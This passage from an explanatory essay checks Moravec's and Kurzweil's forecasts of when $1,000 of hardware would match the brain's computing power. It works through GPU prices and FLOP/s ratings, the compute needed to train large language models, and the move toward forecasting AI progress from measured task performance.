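Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware dates are easier to check. In 2020, by Carlsmith's figures, an NVIDIA V100 provided about 1e14 FLOP/s for around $10,000. That is a price for data centres, and the speed is for 16-bit numbers. Gamers could buy similar arithmetic for much less. NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 3080 in September 2020 at $699 and the RTX 5080 in January 2025 at $999, with these ratings:

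| | V100, 2020 price | RTX 3080, 2020 | RTX 5080, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $10,000 | $699 | $999 |
| FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers | about 1.5e13 | 3e13 | 5.6e13 |
| FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers | about 1e14 | 1.2e14 | 2.3e14 |
| FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers | not supported | not supported | 9e14 |
| Cost of 1e14 FLOP/s at 16 bits | $10,000 | $590 | $440 |
| Cost of 1e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits | $100,000 | $5,900 | $4,400 |

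The graphics-card prices are launch prices, and shortages often pushed actual prices higher. The cards' 16-bit speeds fall by half if the chip keeps its running totals at 32 bits, as training often requires.

At the full 16-bit rating, $1,000 first bought Moravec's 1e14 in 2018, when NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 2080 Ti at $999. With the more precise totals, it did so by 2025. With 32-bit numbers throughout, it still buys only about half that. But his figure was in instructions, and the conversion Grace used makes it 3e13 FLOP/s, which the 2020 card just reached at 32 bits. On the most generous of these four readings, $1,000 bought enough slightly before the 2020s, and on the strictest it does not yet, but the other two support his forecast. All four count graphics chips, which helps his forecast because they are far faster at arithmetic than the general-purpose processors on his graph.

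The result for Carlsmith's 1e15 is less clear-cut. At 8 bits, the precision he guessed would be enough for synapses, the RTX 5080 performs about 4.5e14 operations per second, a little under half of his figure. It passes 1e15 only with 4-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros, which doubles its rating to 1.8e15. Data-centre chips passed 1e15 some time ago, and a single Rubin GPU now performs 4e15 at 16 bits, but such chips cost far more than $1,000.

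Kurzweil was wrong that $1,000 would buy 2e16 operations per second by 2023. The 2025 card is about 90 times too slow at 16 bits and 11 times too slow on the most generous rating. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, as it recently has for AI chips, $1,000 will buy 2e16 operations per second at 16 bits in about 2036. That growth rate may be too optimistic for graphics cards, because at launch prices a dollar bought only about a third more 16-bit arithmetic in 2025 than in 2020.

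All these dates are based only on arithmetic speed, not memory. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes of memory, and Moravec thought the brain held the equivalent of 100 terabytes. Matching that would take more than 6,000 cards and cost over $6 million.

### Whether the match was luck

AI systems of late 2026 can do much of what Carlsmith listed in 2020. They write working programs from a description, solve competition mathematics at the highest level, and produce detailed reviews of scientific papers. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and they often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still sometimes state false things with confidence, and training them takes far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime. Moravec was forecasting robots, and no robot can yet do the full range of physical work that an ordinary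 person does.

So capable AI did appear around when $1,000 of hardware reached Moravec's estimate. The computation needed to run these systems also fits his estimate fairly well. Li's central estimate of the size of GPT-5.5 implies that it needs at most about 3e13 FLOP/s to write at the speed of speech, about a third of Moravec's 1e14. This is evidence that Moravec's figure was roughly right.

The date is another matter, because training was a much larger obstacle than running. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that took

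6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11 ≈ 3e23 FLOP

If training runs have since grown fivefold a year, as Epoch AI reports for leading language models, the largest runs of 2026 use about 5e27 FLOP. That is 5,000 times the computation Cotra assigned to a human brain over 32 years. A computer running at 1e14 FLOP/s would need 1.6 million years to complete such a run, and one of Moravec's factory machines, with 1,000 times that power, would need 1,600 years.

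Moravec underestimated both the computation that training would need and the money companies would spend on it, and the second error offset the first. He had expected nobody to use a $20 million machine for one person's work. Companies now spend far more than that on a single training run, because they can copy the result and sell it to millions of people. Moravec had described this kind of copying for robots, but he did not account for its economics when he estimated his date. If developers had waited until $1,000 of hardware could train such a model in a year, they would have waited until about 2059 at recent rates of improvement.

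The success is also easier to claim because the hardware budget is flexible. With Grace's budget of $1 million, Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power gives a date of about 2009, shortly before deep learning took off. With $1,000, it gives a date in the 2020s, when language models became widely useful. A supporter could count either as a success. Shulman's point that the boom came in the right range of computing power therefore holds, but the range is so wide that the match is weak evidence for the method.

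### Brain equivalents in 2026

Some researchers still use the brain as a unit of measurement, as Sharma did in 2026 when converting a civilisation's computing power into human brains. Sharma used a range of 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s per brain, so a single Rubin GPU could count as anything from four brains to a twenty-fifth of one. Such a unit can convey the scale of a large data centre, but not whether the data centre could do the work of that many people. Carlsmith warned in 2020 against using his estimates to judge which actual computers would match human performance.

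Forecasters have largely moved to measuring what AI systems do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. The group's original model extrapolates from those measurements to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Like Cotra's forecast, this one depends on growth in computing power and better algorithms, but it estimates how much effective compute is needed from the performance of existing AI systems rather than from the brain.
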